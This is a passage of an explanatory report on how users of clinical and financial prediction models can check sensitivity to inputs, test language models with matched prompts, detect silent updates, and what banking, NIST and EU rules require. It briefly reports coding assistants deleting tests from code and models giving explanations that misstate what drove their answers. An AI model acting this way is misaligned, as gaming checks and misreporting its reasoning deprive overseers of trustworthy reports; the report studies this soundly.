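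A user who suspects that a model is being used for a new purpose can ask what outcome the developers trained it to predict, which patients were in the data, and what treatment those patients received. The model's curves can't justify a decision that would change that treatment.

### What a user needs at each review

A user who reviews the model regularly, say every six months, needs the curves from the previous review. Without them, the manager can't tell whether an emergency effect of 0.9 days at age 70 is new. It also helps to keep the sheet of expected effects with the curves, because people forget what they expected.

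The user also needs the current curves, even if the vendor says nothing has changed, because they would show an unannounced update. The software should calculate both sets on the same patients, since a new mix of patients can move a partial dependence curve even when the model stays the same. If the curves still differ, the model has changed, and the vendor should be able to explain why.

The plots should show the ranges of the current inputs alongside the ranges in the original data. For the hospital, this would show a growing group of patients over 80, an age range where the developers had few cases. A list of recent changes in treatment or admissions that the inputs don't capture would also help. In the second version of INFLUENCE, for example, the inputs didn't capture the spread of drug treatment before surgery. The person who works on the ward is probably the best source for this list.

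Recent outcomes are the only one of these items that can show whether the predictions are still right. They should cover the same patients the model made predictions for, with separate results and patient numbers for each group that matters to the decision. A useful entry for the ward would be "36 emergency patients, mean predicted stay 4.2 days, mean actual stay 3.2 days". If outcomes are rare or slow to arrive, the user needs to know how old the latest ones are. At the same meeting, somebody should ask what staff now use the prediction for, because the curves and figures will not show that they have started using it to decide whom to phone.

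## What takes the place of feature sensitivity in a language model?

Suppose the hospital replaces its length-of-stay formula with a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and produces text. A nurse pastes in an admission note and asks whether the patient will need a bed for more than three days. The ward manager can no longer ask for a curve of predicted stay against age, because the model has no input called age and its answer is a paragraph. The note may give the patient's age as "78", as "born in 1948" or not at all.

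The same note may also get a different answer an hour later, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that practitioners find a single output misleading. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find the model's rare outputs. Most users also reach the model through a provider, which can change it even when no one on the ward has changed anything.

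Switching emergency from 1 to 0 in the formula changes only that fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that editing a fact in a text always changes the wording too, and the model may react to either change.

### Matched prompts

A user can still produce sensitivity information by experiment, using prompts that differ in one factor:

1. Someone who knows the domain fills in a sheet of expected effects, as the ward manager did for the formula. Emergency admission should matter. Typing errors, the order of the sentences and the patient's favourite football team should not.
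2. For each of several dozen real notes, they make one copy per factor, changing only that factor. They also make a copy that rewords about as much text without changing its meaning.
3. They run every version several times, each in a fresh conversation with the same settings.
4. They code each answer, for example as yes or no.
5. They compare the answers to each edited note with the answers to the original, and with the variation among the original's own answers.

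If the hospital runs one note ten times and gets eight yes answers and two no, two of those answers picked at random differ with probability 2 × 8 × 2 / (10 × 9) = 36%. With typing errors added, the note gets seven yes and three no, so an answer to this version differs from an answer to the original with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. With a planned admission, it gets one yes and nine no, and the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Somebody who ran the original and the version with typing errors once each would have a 38% chance of seeing the answer change, but two runs of the original differ almost as often.

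Over 50 notes, the invented results might look like this:

| Version of the note | Answers that differ from the original's | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 8% | 60% |
| Reworded | 13% | 59% |
| Typing errors | 14% | 61% |
| Football team mentioned | 25% | 72% |
| Planned admission instead of emergency | 45% | 20% |

Admission type has a large effect, as it should. Typing errors change more answers than a simple rerun does, but hardly more than rewording, so the model is sensitive to wording in general rather than to typing errors. The effect of the football team is a real problem, at 12 points above that of rewording. If that difference varies between notes with a standard deviation of 30 points, its standard error is 30/√50 = 4.2 points, so a 12-point difference is unlikely to be chance, while a 1-point difference could easily be. Rewording also changes individual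 answers in both directions, but the share of "yes" answers stays almost the same.

The table takes 50 × 5 × 10 = 2,500 runs. Testing factors in combination, which would reveal interactions, takes many more. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* combined five two-valued patient characteristics to make 32 versions of each of 19 clinical cases, and ran each version 25 times. Extra runs don't make up for too few cases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the uncertainty from the 18 or fewer dilemmas in each comparison.

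Huang's experiment also shows that the form of the question needs checking. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, answered pairs of questions, one asking whether they approved of an action and the other whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, tended strongly to answer "no" to both, partly because "no" was listed second. One remedy is to let the model answer freely and have a second model classify the answer. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites researchers who blame rigid scoring for much of the sensitivity that others have reported, but adds that the classifying model may itself be sensitive to wording, which also needs measuring.

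### Rewriting patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in medicine, reported in *The Medium is the Message*. They edited each of 208 patient questions about cancer and general health in nine ways that should not affect treatment. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or changed the text to capitals or lower case. GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times.

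Advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an edit than when the researchers reran the original message. The increase was largest for a colourful tone, at 13 points, and was 6 points for extra spaces alone. Wrong advice to stay at home rose by about 4 points on average. The researchers describe this as brittleness and don't claim that any particular edit reliably shifts the advice in one direction.

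When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 exam-style cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalysed the data from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had concluded that language models were more sensitive than human readers to gender and style. When they compared the effects with those of paraphrases that altered a similar amount of text, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models. Rerunning the original prompt was too weak a control, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the variation between runs could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

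The method can detect an effect of gender. When Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. But the reanalysis used only 100 patient messages, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, so it could have missed small effects. If a patient's advice depends on how they happened to phrase a message rather than on their gender, they are still badly served, and removing gender from the messages would not help.

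Models can also be compared with human readers. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and five models judged original and rewritten cases. GPT-4o matched the physicians on the originals, with 91.7% accuracy against their 90.5%, but lost 10 points when the tone was colourful. A further analysis included only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after rewriting. On those cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. Choosing cases this way guarantees that the physicians look stable, but it also makes it less likely that the rewriting changed something medically important.

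The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might handle the same edits better. The evidence on 2026 models comes from other tasks. In March 2026, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues gave 705 dental X-rays, each with 12 versions of the patient's details, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, 2026). Race and sex labels shifted average ratings by less than 6% of one step on the scale. Some models' output also changed when the fields read "Not stated" rather than being left out. The choice of model mattered far more, since the three models' diagnoses agreed little better than chance.

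*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an added instruction meant to curb overconfident clinical answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual answers were unanimous across five runs only 68% of the time, but the instruction's average benefit was large in every run, and two paraphrases worked about as well. A user of these models could therefore trust a well-measured average effect more than any one answer.

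### A factor that should matter

A model that ignored every edit would pass all the tests for irrelevant factors, so a user also needs to test factors that should change the answer. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, asked models whether a drug was suitable in 312 cases where a genetic mutation makes the tumour resistant to it and 418 where the mutation makes the tumour respond to it.

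Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed the drug in 81.4% of the resistant cases and 82.3% of the responsive ones, so it showed no sign of using the difference. Claude Opus 5 endorsed it in 23.7% of the resistant cases and 70.1% of the responsive ones. Among cases with the same gene and strength of evidence, Claude Opus 5's gap was 39.7 points, the largest of the nine models compared. The researchers chose this measure after seeing that their planned test had found little, so the result needs to be confirmed on new cases.

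The 23.7% may overstate the problem because experts don't always agree on which mutations cause resistance. Where a second database confirmed the resistance, four models from three companies endorsed the drug in at most 2.4% of cases.

### Detecting a change after an update

The same prompts become a monitoring tool if the user saves them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set and rerunning it whenever the provider, the model version or the prompt template changes. The simplest measure, which *RADE* (2026) gives as a formula, is the share of saved requests whose outcome differs between versions:

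change between versions = number of saved requests with a different outcome / number of saved requests

This misses changes in an answer's content when its category stays the same, and it needs a baseline for how often answers change without an update. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), in a comparison of GPT models from March and June 2023, the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A 5% change after an update might therefore be ordinary variation.

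Matched prompts show more than unrelated ones. Suppose that before an update, changing an emergency admission to a planned one reduced the hospital model's "yes" answers from 60% to 20%, and after the update the same change reduces them from 58% to 45%. The rate of "yes" answers to the original notes has barely changed, but the effect of admission type has fallen from 40 percentage points to 13, and the ward manager can ask whether the smaller effect makes sense.

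Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this with an investment task. Models read a fixed business pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. Each test used 5,400 runs. For each model that Facchini tested at least twice under the same name, the table shows how much more the model invested in founders from elite universities, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

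| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For GPT-4.1, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years when tested together, though no single effect passed the strictest test. The prompts were identical character for character, so the change came from the provider's side or from chance. The five-week rise for Claude Fable 5.1 passed that test. The halving for GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and that model had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single test, so Facchini interprets the halving as instability. Each model had only one repeat, so several tests in the same week would make even the Claude result more convincing.

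Replacing a model can change the form of an effect as well as its size. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the gap in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so a fund that checked only the amounts would have thought the new model was fairer.

Coding assistants show sharper changes. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that three successive versions of Claude Opus deleted the tests from Rust code, while the fourth, Opus 4.6, kept all 28. Overall accuracy can conceal such changes, since common updates can leave overall performance intact. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared four versions of a text classifier on matched inputs and found 16 cases of worse behaviour. A single failure is weaker evidence. *Test Before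 You Deploy* (2026) suggests a silent change in Claude Sonnet 4 because its code passed every test one day and failed one the next, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain that.

Users can't rely on providers to tell them when a model changes. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and had given less notice than they promised in both cases he could check. Google had begun sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor. Users are therefore safer if they run the saved set on a schedule as well as after announcements, and record the date, the settings and the model version that the provider's system returns with each answer.

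### Asking the model what influenced it

It would be much easier to ask the model which parts of the note mattered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help anyone predict what the model will do. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

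gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about how it decides.

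But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A user who believed the explanation would have expected the pedestrians' sex to make no difference, and only the matched prompt revealed that it did.

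Ashrafi and Daneshjou found similar gaps in medical cases, where models often stated that a mutation caused resistance to a drug but recommended the drug anyway. When the researchers falsely told each model that it had concluded the opposite, all seven hosted models endorsed the drug more often, and GPT-4o did so in 95.2% of cases. A model's account of its earlier reasoning can therefore depend on what the user has just told it.

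A user can also ask the model for the smallest change to the input that would alter its answer, then make that change and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines this kind of explanation as faithful if it does. In a related test in *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make a small, realistic change to a medical exam question so that a different option became correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. Other models marked the attempts, and most of the six were small or old, so newer ones may do better. The user would still have to run the model on the changed input to find out whether an explanation is right, so these explanations are a good source of factors to test but don't replace testing.

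## What do users say they need to know?

The checks described so far take effort, so they are worthwhile only if someone wants the results. The ward manager who asks how many days the model adds for an emergency admission is an invented example, but since 2019 researchers have asked real users what they want to know about a model, mostly in interviews with a few dozen people or fewer. Hardly any of those users ask how a prediction changes when an input changes, but many ask whether the model suits the cases they deal with, and sensitivity information can answer part of that question.

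### People who build models

Model builders make the clearest requests for sensitivity information. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, financial institutions wanted to test small input changes, and one organisation wanted to cross-reference drifting features with influential ones. Both requests came from a group of about twenty data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked them about their difficulties and then whether explainability would help, a question that encourages people to say yes.

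This group's other wishes were also those of developers. One data scientist, for example, suspected that a model with 60 features might work as well with 5. A second group of about thirty people described how their organisations already used explanations. About half were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives and the rest were professors. None reported deploying a method that explains a whole model, such as a partial dependence curve. A few organisations gave explanations to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, but in the cases the paper lists, the explanations were importance scores for individual predictions. The study therefore records what builders wanted and what they had decided to give users such as the loan officers, who might have asked for something else.

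### Clinicians

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. The interviewers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. Clinicians in both departments wanted to know which features had produced a prediction, to compare it with their own judgment, especially when the two disagreed. They expected this information both for the individual patient and for patients in general.

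That is close to what the ward manager does with a sheet of expected effects, although a list of important features leaves out the direction of each effect. The researchers chose clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools and were therefore more likely than most to ask about features.

*Hello AI* (2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. They wanted to know much more than the reasons for single predictions, including the model's known strengths and limits, its point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. For instance, a pathologist might know that one colleague tends to grade tumours more severely than another, and would want to know the same about the model. Cai, Winter and colleagues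 (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe training materials for an AI assistant for pathologists and report that these affected the strategies pathologists used.

#### Which patients was it built on?

In more recent interviews, clinicians talked more about data than about features. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. They showed each person three descriptions of the same model. The first was a model card, a short document originally meant for developers. The second was a Model Facts sheet, which adapts the idea for clinicians. The third followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers.

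Most of the clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients at one stage of cancer would suit a patient at the next. The clinicians also wanted performance figures that related to their decisions, since they could not judge from an AUC whether a model was good enough to act on. They needed warnings to be specific and the information to be available inside the software, with a short version first. They liked the first page of the Model Facts sheet most and the model card least. Feature effects were not among the four main themes.

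In one disagreement close to this subject, some AI experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside the model's intended range, but a clinician objected that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. A feature effect would show how much a difference in age changes the prediction. In the hospital model, entering 65 instead of 72 for an emergency patient shortens the predicted stay by 7 × 0.07 = 0.49 days. A doctor might decide that half a day is too little to worry about, or might want to know why the model has no measure of fitness other than age.

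#### Does it agree with clinical reasoning?

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports similar priorities. Closed-loop devices record brain signals and adjust their treatment, such as electrical stimulation, in response. The researchers interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and eleven raised concerns about the output, including its safety and its benefit to patients. Only three brought up formal explanation methods unprompted, and they wanted to see the top predictors or explore what-if scenarios.

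Even if the 20 had been a random sample, three would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 3% and 38%. The field is also unusual because few doctors know what effect to expect from a raw brain signal, whereas they know roughly how age or blood pressure should affect a patient's risk. Clinicians who use models with familiar inputs might be more interested.

One interviewee described a project in which a hormone level was significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level merely indicated that a patient was taking a drug given only to the very sick. As with asthma and pneumonia, someone with medical knowledge recognised a misleading pattern once they could see which feature the model relied on. The clinicians in this study said they trusted a system more when it matched their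 own reasoning, and a feature effect is one way to check whether it does.

#### What led to this alert?

Nurses who receive alerts have asked more directly for the reasons behind them. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, one nurse wanted to know what had led to a notification, how the patient had been trending, and whether patients who show one symptom also tend to show another. The nurses also wanted to test the model themselves. *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* reports a suggestion to show whether each factor raises or lowers a patient's total risk. Patients generally wanted to see all the factors, including those they could not change.

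A larger European study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026), lists users' questions to vendors, including which features the model relied on for a particular decision. Other questions cover the tool's purpose, training data, validation, limits and possible misuse. The study drew on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, though the formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions held in Rostock. The suggested answers to the question about features include feature importance and partial dependence plots. Partial dependence plots are a poor answer because they show averages, which reveal little about one decision. They would better suit a question missing from the list, about how the model's predictions for patients generally change as a feature changes.

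Some of these clinicians did not want to examine models at all. A radiologist assumed that someone responsible had checked every program on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues consider this assumption dangerous. They argue that current certification rules are poorly suited to AI, which leaves quality control to users who often don't know they are responsible for it. A urologist in the same study wanted a "More Information" button for doubtful results.

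*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for a system that recommends ventilator settings. Future users first saw mock-ups of 17 kinds of explanation. They chose two to appear beside the recommendation, the system's certainty and a warning when an input was highly unusual. They put feature importance, simplified rules and a list of the available inputs on a second screen. They also saw counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the inputs would alter the output, but did not choose them. Four physicians and four nurses then reviewed a prototype. The physicians found the second screen useful, but the nurses thought it had too much detail.

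### Banks, factories and public services

Bank staff may have used sensitivity information for years without calling it that. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025 and asked each to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally wouldn't consider a model unless it was accurate and compliant. Ease of understanding then largely determined whether staff adopted it.

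One interviewee presented SHAP plots of a credit-scoring model to a business team, which could not understand them because it was "so used to the regression coefficients". A regression coefficient is a feature effect, since it gives the change in the model's score for each unit of a feature. SHAP values don't give this, so the team had lost information it knew how to read. The interviewee solved the problem by sorting the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex relation to the score. This restored the direction of each effect and some of its shape, but not its size.

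The story comes from the person who gave the presentation, and Evite and colleagues did not interview the business team about it. Still, it suggests that a loan department may reject an explanation for describing the wrong quantity. Another interviewee used language models to put Shapley values into plain words, and a third warned that somebody must keep checking the results by hand.

In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), process-control experts reviewed explanations of recommended machine settings. They skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. One expert with no background in SHAP found the section on SHAP values unclear. The experts also preferred "73% of max speed" to a figure in raw units. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026),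 a study in manufacturing, found that workers' ratings of explanations varied more than developers' did. Participants wanted a short summary first, with details for those who needed them.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes calls by researchers to stop concentrating on predicting who should get a service and to support workers' decisions instead. These are researchers' views, but they suggest that a caseworker may object to what a model predicts rather than to how it weighs its inputs.

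### Showing people a curve

Most of these studies asked people about explanations in general, but *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed them an actual feature effect. The participants were 32 adults around Vancouver with no technical knowledge of AI. Each considered one or more of four decisions, such as pricing a house or responding to a predicted risk of diabetes. The researchers first asked participants what explanation they would want, then gave them cards showing 12 kinds of information to choose from, rank and combine. One card, called feature shape, used a line to show how the prediction changed with a single feature.

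Without the cards, participants tended to ask how accurate the AI was, which factors it used and how much data it had learned from. With the cards, many used the feature-shape line to reason about changes. One participant noticed that a little more exercise would greatly lower the predicted risk of diabetes where the line was steep but would hardly lower it where the line was flat. Another wanted to use such lines to see whether gender, age or ethnicity affected the prediction.

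Participants also noticed the card's main weakness. One pointed out that a large old house may be worth less than a small new one, so a line for size alone could mislead. They wanted the curve to assume that all other features were close to those of their own house. This describes an individual conditional expectation curve, though the participant probably didn't know the term. Participants had much more trouble with the card for interactions, a coloured grid for two features at once, and only a few read it correctly.

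The participant who thought about exercise read the curve correctly but used it to plan a change in behaviour, which a predictive model's curve can't support. Jin and colleagues warn about this mistake for attributions, and the warning also applies to curves. The content of the cards was invented, and the participants were members of the public making personal decisions, so the study shows that untrained people can follow a curve but not that a nurse would use one at work.

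### No need, or no idea that it exists?

Users rarely name sensitivity information, but several of their questions overlap with it. The table applies those questions to the hospital's length-of-stay model.

| Question | Asked in studies by | Best answer | What a feature effect would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model built on patients like mine? | Mingels and colleagues, Schopp and colleagues | Number of patients in the training data by age and type of admission | What the model assumes at ages with few patients |
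| Is it good enough for my decision? | Mingels and colleagues, Goerss and colleagues | Recent errors for the relevant group of patients | A suggestion of which group to check first |
| Why did it make this prediction? | Tonekaboni and colleagues, Goerss and colleagues | The inputs it used and each one's contribution | How the prediction would differ if one input were different |
| Does it agree with clinical reasoning? | Tonekaboni and colleagues, Schopp and colleagues | A comparison of its effects with what clinicians expect | The effects needed for that comparison |

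Users may not mention this information because they don't need it. The ventilator study supports this view: its users saw many kinds of explanation and gave the most prominent places to certainty and warnings. The engineers who skipped the attributions already had them on the screen. Many clinicians also expect someone else to examine the model, which is reasonable if that person exists.

Another possible reason is that users don't know they could have it. In *AI for mental health* (Fischer, Mann and colleagues, 2025), 44% of the 45 clinicians surveyed had no formal knowledge of AI, and another 33% had very little. Mingels and colleagues suspect that limited knowledge kept some clinicians from stating their needs. In their interviews, the clinicians talked only generally about whether the training data represented their patients until they saw a section headed "class imbalance" in one of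 the documents. They then called it very important, though too technical as written. The AI experts had raised class imbalance before seeing the document.

The same AI experts' answers are some evidence against this explanation, since the experts presumably knew about feature effects and did not make them a main theme either. But three of the eight worked on medical imaging, where a model has no short list of named features, and the others worked on managing innovation or data infrastructure. Specialists in models based on age and laboratory results might have answered differently.

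Fischer and colleagues conclude from their survey that clinicians prefer prediction and monitoring to interpretability, but the items that scored low were treatment suggestions and graphs of how symptoms are connected. A psychiatrist could reject both and still want to know how much poor sleep raises a patient's predicted risk. Of the clinicians surveyed, 98% considered sleep quality a suitable input, while those at universities disagreed with those elsewhere about heart rate. Clinicians with such views could fill in a sheet of expected effects, whether or not they would think to ask for the curves.

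Lack of awareness probably explains much of why users don't mention sensitivity information in interviews, but lack of need better explains what they choose to have in front of them during a shift. A nurse answering an alarm at night has no time for a curve of risk against age, but might want one at a meeting that decides whether to keep the model. Most of the clinical studies collected users' views on information for use during a shift, or didn't specify a situation. A better test would be to ask users what they want, show them the effects in a model they already use, and ask again with a specific decision in mind. Jin and colleagues did something like this, but with members of the public and imaginary models.

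### Wanting information and benefiting from it

People can ask for something that would not help them. The clinicians in the mental health survey said they would trust predictions with an accuracy of about 80%, and they most wanted to predict suicidality. Suppose 2 in 100 patients attempt suicide in a given year. A model that predicts "no attempt" for everyone would be 98% accurate, easily meeting the clinicians' standard, but would never identify a patient at risk. Fischer and colleagues regard the 80% as an intuitive benchmark.

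Users also often ask how much data a model was trained on, which is of limited value. A clinician in the Dutch interviews wanted to use it to judge how good a model was. But INFLUENCE, the breast-cancer tool, was trained on plenty of data and still predicted cancer in the other breast poorly in Leuven.

Users may also like an explanation that misleads them. Jin and colleagues' participants chose feature attributions in 143 of 248 card selections and found them easy to understand. One participant saw that body weight had a larger bar than exercise and planned to change their diet rather than go to the gym. Feature attributions, like curves, can't support such a plan.

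Tonekaboni et al. found that clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. An explanation can serve this purpose well even when the model is wrong. If clinicians mainly trust systems that agree with them, they may welcome a curve that confirms a mistaken belief and dismiss one that would correct it.

People who agree to an interview are unlikely to be typical either. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and interviewed eight, and everyone who gave a reason for refusing said they had no time. Busy clinicians are the most likely to ignore a new screen, so the volunteers' wishes may overstate how much information their colleagues would use.

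Users' lack of interest in information is equally weak evidence that it would be useless. The clinician was able to recognise the misleading hormone level because the project had revealed which feature mattered, whether or not anyone had asked for that information. To find out whether sensitivity information helps, researchers have to give it to some users and not to others, include models that are wrong, and compare the two groups' decisions.

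## What do rules and standard documents tell users about sensitivity?

Users who want to see a model's feature effects usually have to ask the vendor. The request carries more weight if a rule or standard form names feature effects, but few do. Among the main documents in banking, technical standards, European law and medicine, only US banking guidance from 2011 recommends sensitivity analysis by name, and regulators replaced it in April 2026. The others deal mostly with intended use, limitations, performance and monitoring.

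### Banking guidance before and after April 2026

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, advised American banks on how to build, check and use models. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the OCC, which regulates national banks. The text mentions sensitivity analysis seven times. In the main passage, the regulators advised banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and check that the outputs stay within an expected range. They also noted that changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions.

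In the hospital model, raising an emergency patient's age from 70 to 71 adds 0.07 days to the prediction. If it added a whole day, a validator would want to know why. But deciding what range to expect takes the kind of knowledge a ward manager or loan officer has.

SR 11-7 also covered banks that buy a model and can't see its code. The regulators said these banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which means comparing the model with other models or data. They added that reports giving decision-makers a range of estimates for different input values can show how accurate and stable a model is.

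The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The word "sensitivity" does not appear in it.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Advised during development, validation and monitoring | No mention |
| Reports with estimates for different inputs | Described as useful to decision-makers | No mention |
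| Vendor models | More reliance on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where the code is hidden | Understand the design, data and performance, and monitor whether the model remains fit for purpose |
| Cases where users override the model | Record and analyse them | No mention |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |

The new guidance still gives users a role. The regulators say users benefit from understanding a model's limitations, monitoring its performance, periodically reviewing its relevance and supplementing its output with other information. A bank should consider analyzing a new use further before extending a model to it. For vendor models, the regulators recommend comparing predictions with outcomes to see whether the models are accurate, reliable and still fit for purpose.

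Nothing in SR 26-2 discourages sensitivity analysis. The regulators suggest "interpretability measures", which presumably include feature effects, as a practical way to assess models whose theory is hard to evaluate. The text is also down to 12 pages from 21, so some detail had to be cut. But a bank that asks a reluctant vendor for feature effects can no longer cite current guidance that names them.

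Users also lose the passage on overrides. SR 11-7 treated each override as a sign that a model was not working as intended or had limitations. If users overrode the model often, or if their changes consistently improved the results, it probably needed revision. A bank that follows this advice uses its loan officers' knowledge as evidence about the model. SR 11-7 also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to question a model that approves too many.

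SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. A bank that replaced its credit-scoring formula with a language model would therefore have a model that is harder to examine and not covered by the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the guidance, announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

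### The NIST documentation template

In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft template for public documents about AI models and datasets, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Using the template is voluntary, but each field in it is designated as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. NIST invited comments until September 2026 and intends to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard.

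The basic template for models requires only enough information to identify the model. A more detailed version, the default profile, contains these fields among others:

| Information about the model | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommended |
| Out-of-scope uses | Optional |
| Explainability and interpretability | Optional |
| Performance, overall and by group | Optional |
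| Robustness | Optional |
| How the owner monitors the model, including for drift | Recommended |
| Log of changes after deployment | Optional |
| Effect of each input on the output | No field |

Feature effects fit most naturally in the explainability field, which covers any efforts to make the model's outputs understandable, including whether people can reason about what would have happened with different inputs. A developer could fill it with a curve for every feature, or with one sentence saying the team used SHAP. The robustness field covers whether a model keeps performing well when data shift or somebody attacks it. A model could pass such tests even if its predictions moved in a direction no clinician would accept.

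Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write a profile that can add fields and make optional ones compulsory. A group of hospitals could write one that requires a plot of each feature's effect, with the range of the original data marked. Vendors would not have to follow it unless the hospitals made it a condition of purchase.

The template also covers only the model, not the software around it. In the case study where a feature never reached a model in production, the fault was in that software. A correctly completed template could have shown a steep curve for the feature even though no live prediction used it.

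### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and for the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people and information that helps deployers interpret its output.

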